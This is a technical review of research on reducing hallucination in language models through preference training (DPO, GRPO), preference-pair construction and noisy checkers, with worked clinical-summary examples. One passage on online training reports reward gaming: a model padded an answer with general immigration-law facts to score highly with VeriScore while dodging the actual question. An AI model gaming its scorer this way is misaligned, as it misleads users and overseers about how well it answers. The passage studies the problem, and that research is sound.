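| No training | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| Llama | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 25.56% |
| InternLM | 419.2 | 296.8 | 59.43% | 21.33% |
| Llama, with a document for the chosen response | 877 | 1,347 | 39.43% | 16.16% |

By either measure, pairs from InternLM improved Llama about a third as much as its own pairs did. This may be because the InternLM pairs fit Llama poorly, because InternLM's chosen responses were less accurate, or because its rejected ones contained errors that Llama rarely makes. Gu and colleagues don't report how accurate each source's responses were, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

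The result with the document is more surprising, because those chosen responses should have been the most accurate. False sentences can't easily explain the decline, since Mask-DPO trains only on the chosen sentences that its annotator marks as true. Gu and colleagues suggest that the harm came from using different prompts for the two responses, and report that *FLAME* observed the same thing.

Llama wrote the responses in this version too, so using the right model to write them is not enough. Llama had the document when it wrote them, but the training prompt contained only the question. A response that was likely with the document in the prompt may be very unlikely without it, and raising its probability trains the model to state details as if it still had the document.

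### Could length explain the drop?

The model trained with the document wrote answers averaging 12.6 sentences, compared with 5.3 before training and 4.0 after training on Llama's ordinary pairs. The number of correct sentences rose by 90% and the number of incorrect ones by 183%. If the first five or so sentences of each answer were as accurate as before, only about a third of the added ones were correct.

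Longer answers could therefore have lowered the score even if the model became no more inclined to guess. A model might know only five facts about an obscure topic, and it would have to come up with seven more to fill a twelve-sentence answer. The chosen responses were probably longer than the rejected ones, since the document gave Llama more to write about. DPO can exaggerate such a difference, as Geng and colleagues found with bold headings. But Gu and colleagues don't report the lengths of the training responses.

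Longer answers don't have to be less accurate. In another of their experiments, Llama trained on part of its own data wrote 6.1 sentences per answer, more than before training, and 71% were correct. But these answers were still only half as long as the ones in question, so the result isn't conclusive.

The two explanations also overlap, because a model that has learned to write everything a document would contain, without having the document, will write long answers full of guesses. To test them separately, researchers could cut the document-based responses to the length of the ordinary ones and train again. In another run, they could keep the length but remove every fact that Llama never produces in, say, 16 attempts without the document. If unfamiliar facts are the problem, the second change should help more.

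Gu and colleagues' results also suggest that the document was unnecessary. A single response sampled from the untrained Llama was 48% correct on average, but the best of 16 was 73% correct and the best of 256 was 81%. ANAH-v2 both picked and scored the best responses, so the last two figures are probably somewhat too high. Even so, a model's own samples can often include a preferred response that is much more accurate than its typical one.

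Responses from other models have worked well in some earlier experiments. Tian and colleagues improved Llama-2 with biographies written by Llama-1, and Geng and colleagues improved Tülu with text from a smaller Qwen model that knew less. Those responses probably contained few facts that the model being trained didn't know. If so, whether that model could have written a response matters more than who wrote it.

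### Moving the model towards the corrections

Another option is to fit the model to the preferred responses before DPO. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OPA-DPO, where OPA stands for on-policy alignment. The image model LLaVA-1.5 describes a picture, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. SFT on the corrected descriptions and on existing reference descriptions then makes both kinds more probable. The resulting model serves as the reference model for DPO, which treats both kinds as preferred over the original description. Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO* explains that the SFT step brings the corrections close to what the model would naturally write.

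Yang and colleagues justify the step with the penalty in the goal that DPO shares with RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. A single response $y$ contributes this much to the divergence:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the reference model gives $y$ a probability close to zero, the term grows without limit, and they conclude that DPO can never learn such a response.

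That claim is too strong, because a language model gives every text some probability and the penalty grows only with the logarithm. Raising a response from a probability of $10^{-20}$ to one half contributes about 22.7 to the divergence. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3 units of reward, which a large enough reward could outweigh. A low probability for a whole response also doesn't show that the model wouldn't write that sort of text. A typical response of 100 words or word pieces, each with a probability of 0.6, has a probability below $10^{-22}$. The average probability per piece is a better guide, and Yang and colleagues use it in their measurements.

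Their other argument is more convincing. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the chosen response remains very improbable. With beta at 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown about 3.5 billion-fold. If that growth came entirely from the chosen response, one that started at $10^{-20}$ would have reached only about $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$. DPO would have largely stopped raising its probability, and the model would still almost never write it.

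In the experiments, DPO without the SFT step hardly changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected descriptions, while the full method clearly raised it. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with a hallucination for LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each trained version used the same 4,800 examples.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B |
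|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| SFT step only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| SFT step, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

The full method roughly halved the hallucination rates of DPO alone, but it also included two extra passes of training on the corrected text. A fairer test of the argument compares the share of remaining hallucinations that DPO removes with and without the SFT step before it. That share was larger after SFT in three of the four comparisons. On AMBER, DPO cut the larger model's rate by 40% after the SFT step and by 14% without it. The exception was the smaller model on Object HalBench, where DPO cut the rate by 54% after the step and by 59% without it. So the SFT step probably makes DPO more effective, but much of the total gain comes from the SFT itself.

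Yang and colleagues also compared their method, OPA-DPO, with RLAIF-V, in which the model writes both responses. With 16,000 examples, RLAIF-V lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rates to 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench. On the question-answering benchmark MMHal-Bench, its rate was 38%, compared with 45% for OPA-DPO.

OPA-DPO made the models' descriptions somewhat less detailed. The smaller model went from mentioning 51.6% of the objects in AMBER's images to 47.9%. The trained models also answered "yes" less often when asked whether an object was present, and Yang and colleagues describe them as slightly conservative.

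SFT on outside corrections differs from the training that Gekhman and colleagues warned against because the corrected details are visible in the image, so the model has to see them rather than remember them. The same should hold for summarisation, where a faithful summary states only what is in the article. Staying within the model's knowledge therefore matters most for questions without a source. However, training on details that the model can't make out in the image could still teach it to guess.

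### Mixing in the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive use of on-policy data, in which the model being trained wrote the rejected response in some of the pairs. They compared datasets in which such pairs made up 0%, 10% or 20% of the data, with either very good or mediocre chosen responses.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
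|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Very good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Very good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Mediocre | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Mediocre | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

On-policy data raised AlpacaEval scores by nearly 5 points when the chosen responses were very good, but by less than 2 when they were mediocre. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the quality already in the preference data and can't make up for poor chosen responses.

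The result is less encouraging for hallucination, because TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2 points where the general scores rose most. Their earlier runs that always rejected the model's current output showed a similar pattern. The experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar facts, because only the rejected responses were on-policy.

### Scoring new responses during training

Even pairs that the model wrote itself fit it less well as training changes it. Online reinforcement learning, the kind RLHF uses, avoids this by scoring new responses throughout training. Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares the reward $R_i$ of each with the average of its group:

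$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The model learns only from text it has just written, so its training data can't include a response full of facts that it would never have produced.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied GRPO to long answers. They first had to speed up the scorer. VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and checks each one with a web search, took about two minutes per response, and they cut this to under five seconds. Their reward is

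$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, q$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $F$ is the number that the search supports, and $q$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The settings $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count.

Without the last two terms, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.91 and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78, which favors saying less. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the scores become 1.149 and 1.156, so the longer answer scores slightly higher despite its ten unsupported claims.

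They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first with SFT on its own most accurate responses and then with either DPO or GRPO. The results are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
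| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, accuracy and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and the main version of GRPO, in the last row, were almost equally accurate, but GRPO's win rate was much higher. Most of that difference seems to come from the reward. Chen and colleagues ranked the DPO pairs only by accuracy. When they also rewarded GRPO only for accuracy, its win rate was 43.5%, less than 6 points above DPO's. Adding relevance to the reward raised it by another 11 points. Ranking the DPO pairs by relevance as well might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test that.

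*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better comparison because it uses the same two scoring signals with both methods. One is FActScore, which Gu and colleagues also used. Li, Wang and colleagues designed the other, which is based on what the model already knows. They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model (the version before any instruction training), checked the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the supported ones into a checklist. The reward rises as an answer covers more of the checklist and falls if it contradicts an item. A small model scores the claims, including those outside the list, by predicting whether each is true.

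These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recall compares the number of supported facts with a target of 64.

| Training | FActScore | Recall on LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7% | 0.403 |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0% | 0.407 |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 0.406 |
| DPO, knowledge-based signal | 54.9% | 0.432 |
| GRPO, knowledge-based signal | 55.7% | 0.668 |

With FActScore as the signal, training on new responses improved accuracy by a further 4.6 points and left recall unchanged. With the knowledge-based signal, accuracy was about the same for both methods, but GRPO's answers contained many more supported facts. Online training therefore outperformed training on fixed pairs here, improving either accuracy or detail depending on the scorer.

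### The scorer takes over from the data

Online training removes one way for bad data to reach the model, but it can repeatedly reward responses that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Models also learn to exploit what the scorer doesn't measure. Early in their work, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore rates such an answer highly. This also explains why adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures in their table while the win rate fell to 36.9%.

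Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When they trained the base model only on the predicted truth of its claims, its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. Its recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369 on the LongWiki benchmark, though it rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. On the Factory benchmark, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 15.3% of the time. Training on the checklist alone raised FActScore by just 2 points. The best mixture of the two reached 61.2%, with a LongWiki recall of 0.681.

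A model trained to score answers for accuracy can also make mistakes about unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward models rated unfamiliar answers as correct at test time too. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates, so Kang and colleagues proposed training reward models to be cautious about unfamiliar claims. Li and colleagues trained their truth predictor on claims checked against Wikipedia, but acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes.

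Writing new responses does not prevent hallucination if the reward doesn't measure factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested two models known for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. They found that 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. For QwQ-32B, the figure was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that the rewards for logical reasoning did not take factuality into account.

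The evidence for factual rewards also has a weakness, because nearly all of it comes from automatic scorers. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and testing. They changed the models inside it but kept the same basic procedure, and they did not have people check the results.

How often a model refuses also depends on the reward. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and "I don't know" earned nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 60%. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, guessing was never worse than refusing, and the model guessed. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 method called TruthRL likewise gives separate rewards for correct answers, hallucinations and refusals. The main results of Chen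 and colleagues and of Li and colleagues omit refusal rates, so it is unclear how much of their gain in accuracy came from declining to answer.

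## How can a data pipeline be built to represent the wanted behaviour?

To reduce hallucination, developers mostly build preference pairs by planting errors in correct responses, by sampling several responses from the model and ranking them with a checker, or by correcting the errors in the model's own responses. Nobody seems to have compared all three methods using the same model and source texts. The evidence so far favours using the model's own responses as the rejected ones, because their errors are real, and planting errors only where real ones are too rare to collect. But pairs built from the model's own responses depend on the checker that finds the errors, and checkers are often wrong about individual statements.

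### One hospital note in three designs

Suppose a hospital note reads, "Admitted with shortness of breath. X-ray showed pneumonia. Treated with antibiotics. Furosemide raised from 20 mg to 40 mg." The model has to summarise it for the patient. The three designs might produce these pairs:

| Design | Chosen summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting errors | You had pneumonia, and we gave you antibiotics. We raised your furosemide to 40 mg. | You had pneumonia, and we gave you antibiotics. We raised your furosemide to 60 mg. |
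| Sampling and ranking | We treated your pneumonia with antibiotics and doubled the dose of your water tablet. | You had pneumonia. A scan of your legs found no clots. Take your antibiotics for five more days. |
| Correcting the model's errors | You had pneumonia. We treated it with antibiotics. | You had pneumonia. A scan of your legs found no clots. Take your antibiotics for five more days. |

With injection, the dose is the only difference between the two summaries, so the developer knows exactly what is wrong. Generators like the one by Lakara and colleagues let developers control the kind and number of errors. But if the model often invents scans and rarely gets doses wrong, the pair trains it against the wrong error. Injection also leaves any unsupported details in the chosen reference summary.

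With sampling, both summaries are in the model's own style, and the leg scan is an error the model really makes. But the summaries also cover different things, and a checker has to work out which is more faithful. A checker that doesn't connect "water tablet" with furosemide might reject the better summary. SENTINEL removes much of the difference in coverage by sampling one sentence at a time after a shared beginning.

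Correction also starts from a real error and keeps the rest of the draft. In this example, though, the corrected summary is much shorter and still omits the furosemide. If most corrections delete text, the model may learn to write less. Any error the detector misses stays in both the draft and the correction, so the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

Developers can combine the designs. F-DPO, for example, adds planted errors to a collection of ranked pairs.

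### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of datasets for detecting hallucination, cautions that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer to natural errors, which models make in ordinary use. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors in machine translation are fundamentally different from real hallucinations. Real hallucinations include translations that repeat a phrase over and over or have nothing to do with the original. Erfanian and colleagues, who trained code models on four types of planted error, acknowledge that those types leave out some real mistakes, such as counting one step too many.

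There is also evidence that detectors trained on planted errors can catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on scientific peer reviews with planted errors and tested them on 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. One detector caught all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

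Covering the right errors may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors included 95% to 99% of the mistakes that three models made in multiplication problems, yet training on them didn't teach the models to correct themselves. Correcting a calculation is a different skill from summarising faithfully, so the result only suggests that preference training could fail in the same way.

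A compromise is to make the model produce the errors itself, as HII-DPO does by covering objects in images. *Mycelium* describes a dataset whose builders withheld the text needed to answer each question, so models made unsupported statements on their own.

### Ranking samples with an unreliable checker

Yuxuan Ye and two colleagues at the University of Bristol tested how much the checker matters in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They used two checkers that take little compute: SBERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to the source, and SummaC, which estimates whether the source implies the summary. Four models each wrote two high-probability summaries of every document, and the checkers ranked them. The team then used DPO to train each model on the ranked pairs.

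Training lowered the model's AlignScore in 13 of the 32 runs that used a single checker for ranking, but raised it in every run that used labels from both checkers. For example, the score of GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, started at 59.7 on news summaries and fell to 54.1 after training with SummaC alone, but rose to 71.7 with both checkers.

Ye and colleagues also tried discarding the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the checkers disagreed. They report that this filter helped further, though it lowered the score in 5 comparisons and raised it in 11. Adding a second checker, even without the filter, gave the weakest runs most of their benefit.

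The more faithful summaries were often less informative. GPT-4o-mini preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of eight comparisons, usually because they had more detail.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, tried to prevent this loss of detail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts drawn from the hospital records of 72 patients. A checker labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the record, and each summary received the score

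$$U = n_s - 3n_c - 0.5n_u + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2rn - 2m$$

where $n_s$, $n_c$ and $n_u$ count the three kinds of claim, $n$ is their total, $r$ is the share of repeated text, and $m$ counts phrases in which the model comments on its own task. A summary with four supported claims and no others scores 5. One with ten supported claims and two contradicted ones scores 7, so saying very little doesn't win automatically.

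The pipeline also kept a pair only if the two summaries differed by at most six claims, the chosen one contained at most two apparent contradictions, and the rejected one contained at least one apparent contradiction that the checker flagged with fairly high confidence. These filters left 1,513 pairs.

The checker was poor at judging single claims. Its confident flags were right only about 29% of the time and caught about 18% of the real contradictions. But it flagged an average of 4.8 claims per rejected summary and 0.5 per chosen one, and a difference that large is more reliable than any single flag.

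DPO made the summaries more faithful by several measures, but the improvement was smaller than indicated by scores from the checker used to build the preference pairs. The share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to that checker, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o, which had no part in building the data. The trained model's summaries were also longer and contained more supported claims. In 100 blinded comparisons, two researchers who work on medical text judged the trained model more faithful in 56 and less faithful in 18. On 1,000 later patients from the same hospital system, the share of contradicted claims measured with GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

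Sampling responses from other models gives more variety, but the responses fit the model being trained somewhat less well. For *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) drew each pair of responses from a pool of 12 models and had OpenAI's o3 choose the better one, taking the majority of three judgments. People agreed with 81% of the labels in a sample of 300. The labels also took into account completeness, brevity and citation of sources, so a less faithful response could still be chosen.

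### When real errors are rare

Sampling takes a lot of computation when a model seldom hallucinates. The translation model used by Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* hallucinated in only 0.127% of cases. For German, they had to translate nearly ten million English sentences to find 673 hallucinations.

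An automatic scorer measured how far each translation departed from the meaning of the original, and a translation that scored 0.5 or more counted as a hallucination. For each hallucination, the same model wrote 40 new translations. The one closest in meaning to the original became the chosen response if it scored below 0.5, and the hallucination became the rejected response. Training used a method related to DPO that adds an SFT term for the chosen response. This cut the average hallucination rate across five languages to 0.005%.

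The SFT term was essential. After training on the preference term alone, the model hallucinated on 83,836 of about 473,000 sentences in Russian, up from 186 before training. Training the model to imitate the new translations, without any rejected ones, lowered the average hallucination rate only to 0.078%.

Tang and colleagues then lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 to collect more pairs. The hallucination rate after training rose from 0.005% to 0.018%, or from 120 to 433 hallucinations in about 2.4 million translations. The number more than tripled in every language. They conclude that the quality of the pairs matters more than their quantity.

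The lower threshold made the rule for chosen translations stricter, since they now had to score below 0.45, so the harm probably came from the rejected translations. On the test sentences, the untrained model had about 2.7 times as many translations above 0.45 as above 0.5. If the training sentences were similar, over 60% of the rejected translations in the larger dataset were borderline cases scoring between 0.45 and 0.5, which left clear errors as a smaller share. The test may also have favoured the smaller dataset, because it counted only hallucinations scoring at least 0.5. Even the model trained on the larger dataset hallucinated far less than the untrained model.

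### Correcting the model's own summaries

RAG-HAT, a 2024 pipeline for models that answer from retrieved documents, was an early example of the correction design. A trained detector marked and described each hallucination, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the answer, and the original and corrected answers became a DPO pair. As with GPT-4's corrections of image descriptions, the two answers may differ in style as well as faithfulness.

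Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, introduced hallucination detection-guided self-refinement for preference learning (HDSR-PL). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned the notes of a patient's hospital stay into a plain-language summary, and a detector tagged suspicious words. The model then revised the summary using the notes. It could delete each tagged passage, correct it, or keep it if the notes supported it. The detector checked each new version, and the cycle continued until the detector found nothing more to tag or the cycle reached a fixed limit. The final version became the chosen response, and the first draft became the rejected one.

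One detector, MedCat, links medical terms to standard vocabularies and flags any in the summary that don't appear in the notes. The other, MedAlign, is a language model with written instructions for finding errors.

Two clinicians marked the errors in each summary without knowing which version had produced it, then resolved their disagreements. The summaries were also rated out of 5 for consistency with the notes and for relevance, meaning whether they included the key facts.

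| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| SFT on clinician-written summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Revised with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| Revised with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
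| Preference training on MedCat pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

Preference training roughly halved the number of hallucinations, while SFT on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled it. The preference-trained model also made fewer errors than the revision process that produced its chosen responses. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO can make a model's responses better than the chosen responses it was trained on.

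All of the improvement came from a drop in unsupported facts. The model contradicted the notes eight times before training and eight times after, although revision with MedCat had reduced contradictions to one. MedCat looks for terms that are missing from the notes, so the pairs made with it may mostly have taught the model not to add information. The numbers are too small to be sure.

The rise in relevance from 3.23 to 3.90 suggests that the model didn't improve simply by leaving out key facts. The revision prompt included an instruction to add important information missing from the draft, so the rise may also reflect differences in the pairs other than faithfulness. The clinicians' error counts aren't adjusted for length. GPT-5 made 36 errors on this test, more than the untrained Llama, but it scored higher on relevance and may simply have written more.

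### Why did clinicians' summaries make the model worse?

The clinical data and the error guidelines came from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Two sixth-year medical students annotated 100 summaries written by doctors and found 286 hallucinations. Most of these were probably true, like the journalists' additions to the BBC summaries, but a model that imitates them may learn to add details that its source doesn't contain.

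Llama 2 70B made 2.60 errors per summary after training on 100 original summaries, and 1.55 after training on the same summaries with the hallucinations removed by hand. It missed about the same number of key facts in both cases.

The figures from the two studies agree closely. Hegselmann and colleagues' test collection has 20 notes. If Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues used all of them, their SFT model made 2.85 errors per summary, and the doctors' summaries contained 2.86.

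### How much can 20 notes show?

Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues don't state how many notes they tested or how many pairs they trained on. Even so, the totals allow a rough estimate of chance. If errors occurred independently, the variance of each total would be about equal to the total itself. In fact, errors cluster in certain summaries. In Hegselmann and colleagues' counts for Llama 2, the variance was about 2.4 times the mean. Applying that factor to the totals for prompting and preference training gives the difference between them a standard error of

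$$\sqrt{2.4 \times (29 + 15)} \approx 10$$

The observed difference is 14, or about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The difference between SFT and preference training is 42, or about 3.2 standard errors. So the study shows fairly clearly that preference training beat SFT on the clinicians' summaries, but it doesn't show that preference training improved on the original model.

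Comparing the versions note by note might be more precise, because they all summarised the same notes, but the paper gives only totals. Two smaller models also made fewer errors after preference training, going from 26 to 13 and from 15 to 13, though only one clinician counted those errors. However, the results table labels the MedCat version "best" and gives no result for pairs made with MedAlign. If the researchers chose the detector after seeing the test counts, the estimate of 15 is somewhat too low.

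### From checker errors to pair errors

A developer who has measured a checker's accuracy can estimate the quality of the pairs before training. Suppose a model hallucinates in 30% of its outputs. The checker catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hallucinated | 225 | 75 |
| 700 clean | 70 | 630 |
| Total | 295 | 705 |

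The developer takes chosen responses from the passed outputs and rejected ones from the flagged outputs. Of the chosen responses, 630 out of 705, or 89.4%, are clean. Of the rejected ones, 225 out of 295, or 76.3%, are hallucinated. If the two draws are independent, multiplying the shares gives the mix of pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Hallucinated | 0.894 × 0.763 | 68.2% |
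| Clean | Clean | 0.894 × 0.237 | 21.2% |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 0.106 × 0.763 | 8.1% |
| Hallucinated | Clean | 0.106 × 0.237 | 2.5% |

About 68% of the pairs are right, 29% contain two responses of the same kind, and 2.5% are reversed. In general, if the model hallucinates at rate $h$ and the checker catches a share $s$ of hallucinated outputs and flags a share $f$ of clean ones, the share of correct pairs is

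$$\frac{(1-h)(1-f)}{(1-h)(1-f)+h(1-s)} \times \frac{hs}{hs+(1-h)f}$$

Correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by 27 to 1, so random mistakes like these would do little direct harm. The 29% of pairs that contain no information about whether a response is hallucinated are a larger problem.

The result depends on how often the model hallucinates. If the model hallucinates in only 3% of outputs, most of the same checker's flags would be false alarms. Only about 19% of the pairs would be right, and about 80% would have two clean responses. If the first round of training makes hallucinations this rare, a checker that was good enough for that round may be useless for the second.

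Independence is also a strong assumption, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half the prompts produce hallucinations 55% of the time and the other half 5%, which still averages 30%. If the developer samples two responses per prompt and keeps the pair when the checker flags exactly one, only about 55% of the pairs are right, because most flagged responses to the easy prompts contain no hallucination.

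A second checker can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose it is equally accurate, and the developer keeps only outputs that both checkers flag or both pass. About 93% of the pairs would then be right and 0.1% reversed, but the developer would discard 24% of the outputs. Real checkers miss some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. If neither detects a wrong dose, wrong doses will be about as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones, however many pairs the developer collects.

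Checker errors have a different effect in the correction design. A missed hallucination usually stays in both versions, while a false alarm can lead the model to delete a true statement, which DPO then discourages. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested MedCat on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of its flags were right. HDSR-PL probably worked despite such an imprecise detector because the model could reread the notes and keep flagged passages that were accurate.

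### What to check before training

A developer can run most of these checks on the pairs alone, though a couple need small trial runs.

The most basic check is to read a random sample of pairs and look for errors on both sides. Tang and colleagues had native speakers check the translations their threshold flagged, and 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones were serious errors. Reading only the rejected side would miss errors on the preferred side, such as the 286 hallucinations in the doctors' summaries. An audit of 100 pairs gives a rough error rate. If 10 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. Auditing specialised text is also slow. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary, and at that rate 100 pairs would take each annotator 40 to 60 hours. A second annotator is still worth having, because those annotators agreed on only 59%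 of the errors in model-written summaries.

Another check is to train a small classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones without seeing the source. If the rejected responses were made by changing a dose or date, the classifier should do little better than guessing. If it is right 90% of the time, the pairs probably differ in style, length or some habit of the generator. It is useful to compare it with a classifier that also sees the source, since real hallucinations can have recognisable wording too. Published work only partly supports this check, and using the classifier's accuracy to accept or reject a dataset is an inference. Curci and colleagues found that formatting alone could separate some pairs perfectly, but they didn't show that removing the formatting differences improves training. In *HalluPeer*, detectors trained on one model's planted errors did almost as well on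 errors planted by two other models, so generator habits aren't always a problem.

Better evidence supports comparing the chosen and rejected responses by length and number of claims. Liu and colleagues repeated their training without the rules on coverage and repetition, and the chosen summaries then had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. The resulting model repeated itself about five times as much as the one trained with the rules, and GPT-4o found contradictions in 8.6% of its claims, compared with 7.4%. They removed several rules at once, so length may not be the only cause. A difference in length isn't always a fault. Tang and colleagues' rejected translations were about five times as long as the chosen ones because most of the hallucinations were endless repetitions.

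It also makes sense to count the types of error in the rejected responses and compare them with the errors in a sample of the model's ordinary output. If the model mostly invents scans but the data mostly contain wrong doses, the developer can change the mix of errors in the data before training. HDSR-PL's unchanged count of contradictions suggests why a mismatch matters, but no study here tests whether matching the mix improves the result, so this recommendation is also an inference.

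If the pipeline plants errors, the developer should train a small model on several injection rates and repeat each run with different random seeds, because differences between runs can be due to chance. Across three seeds, Liu and colleagues' contradiction rates had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and Lakara and colleagues' differences between injection levels were no larger than chance could explain. This approach assumes that the best rate for a small model will also suit a large one. A run on randomly labelled pairs is a useful control. In Liu and colleagues' test, such pairs left the contradiction rate at 10.3% by their own checker, while properly labelled pairs brought it to 1.3%, so DPO by itself had almost no effect on the rate.

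Finally, before the first trial run, the developer should choose a judge that played no part in building the data. This check has the clearest published support. Liu and colleagues removed 82% of contradictions according to their own checker, but 45% according to GPT-4o. A second judge helps only if it can detect the errors that matter. Tang and colleagues confirmed their result with a detector for repeated phrases, which found a 92% drop. That is good evidence about repetition, but the detector would miss a fluent translation that gives the wrong dose.
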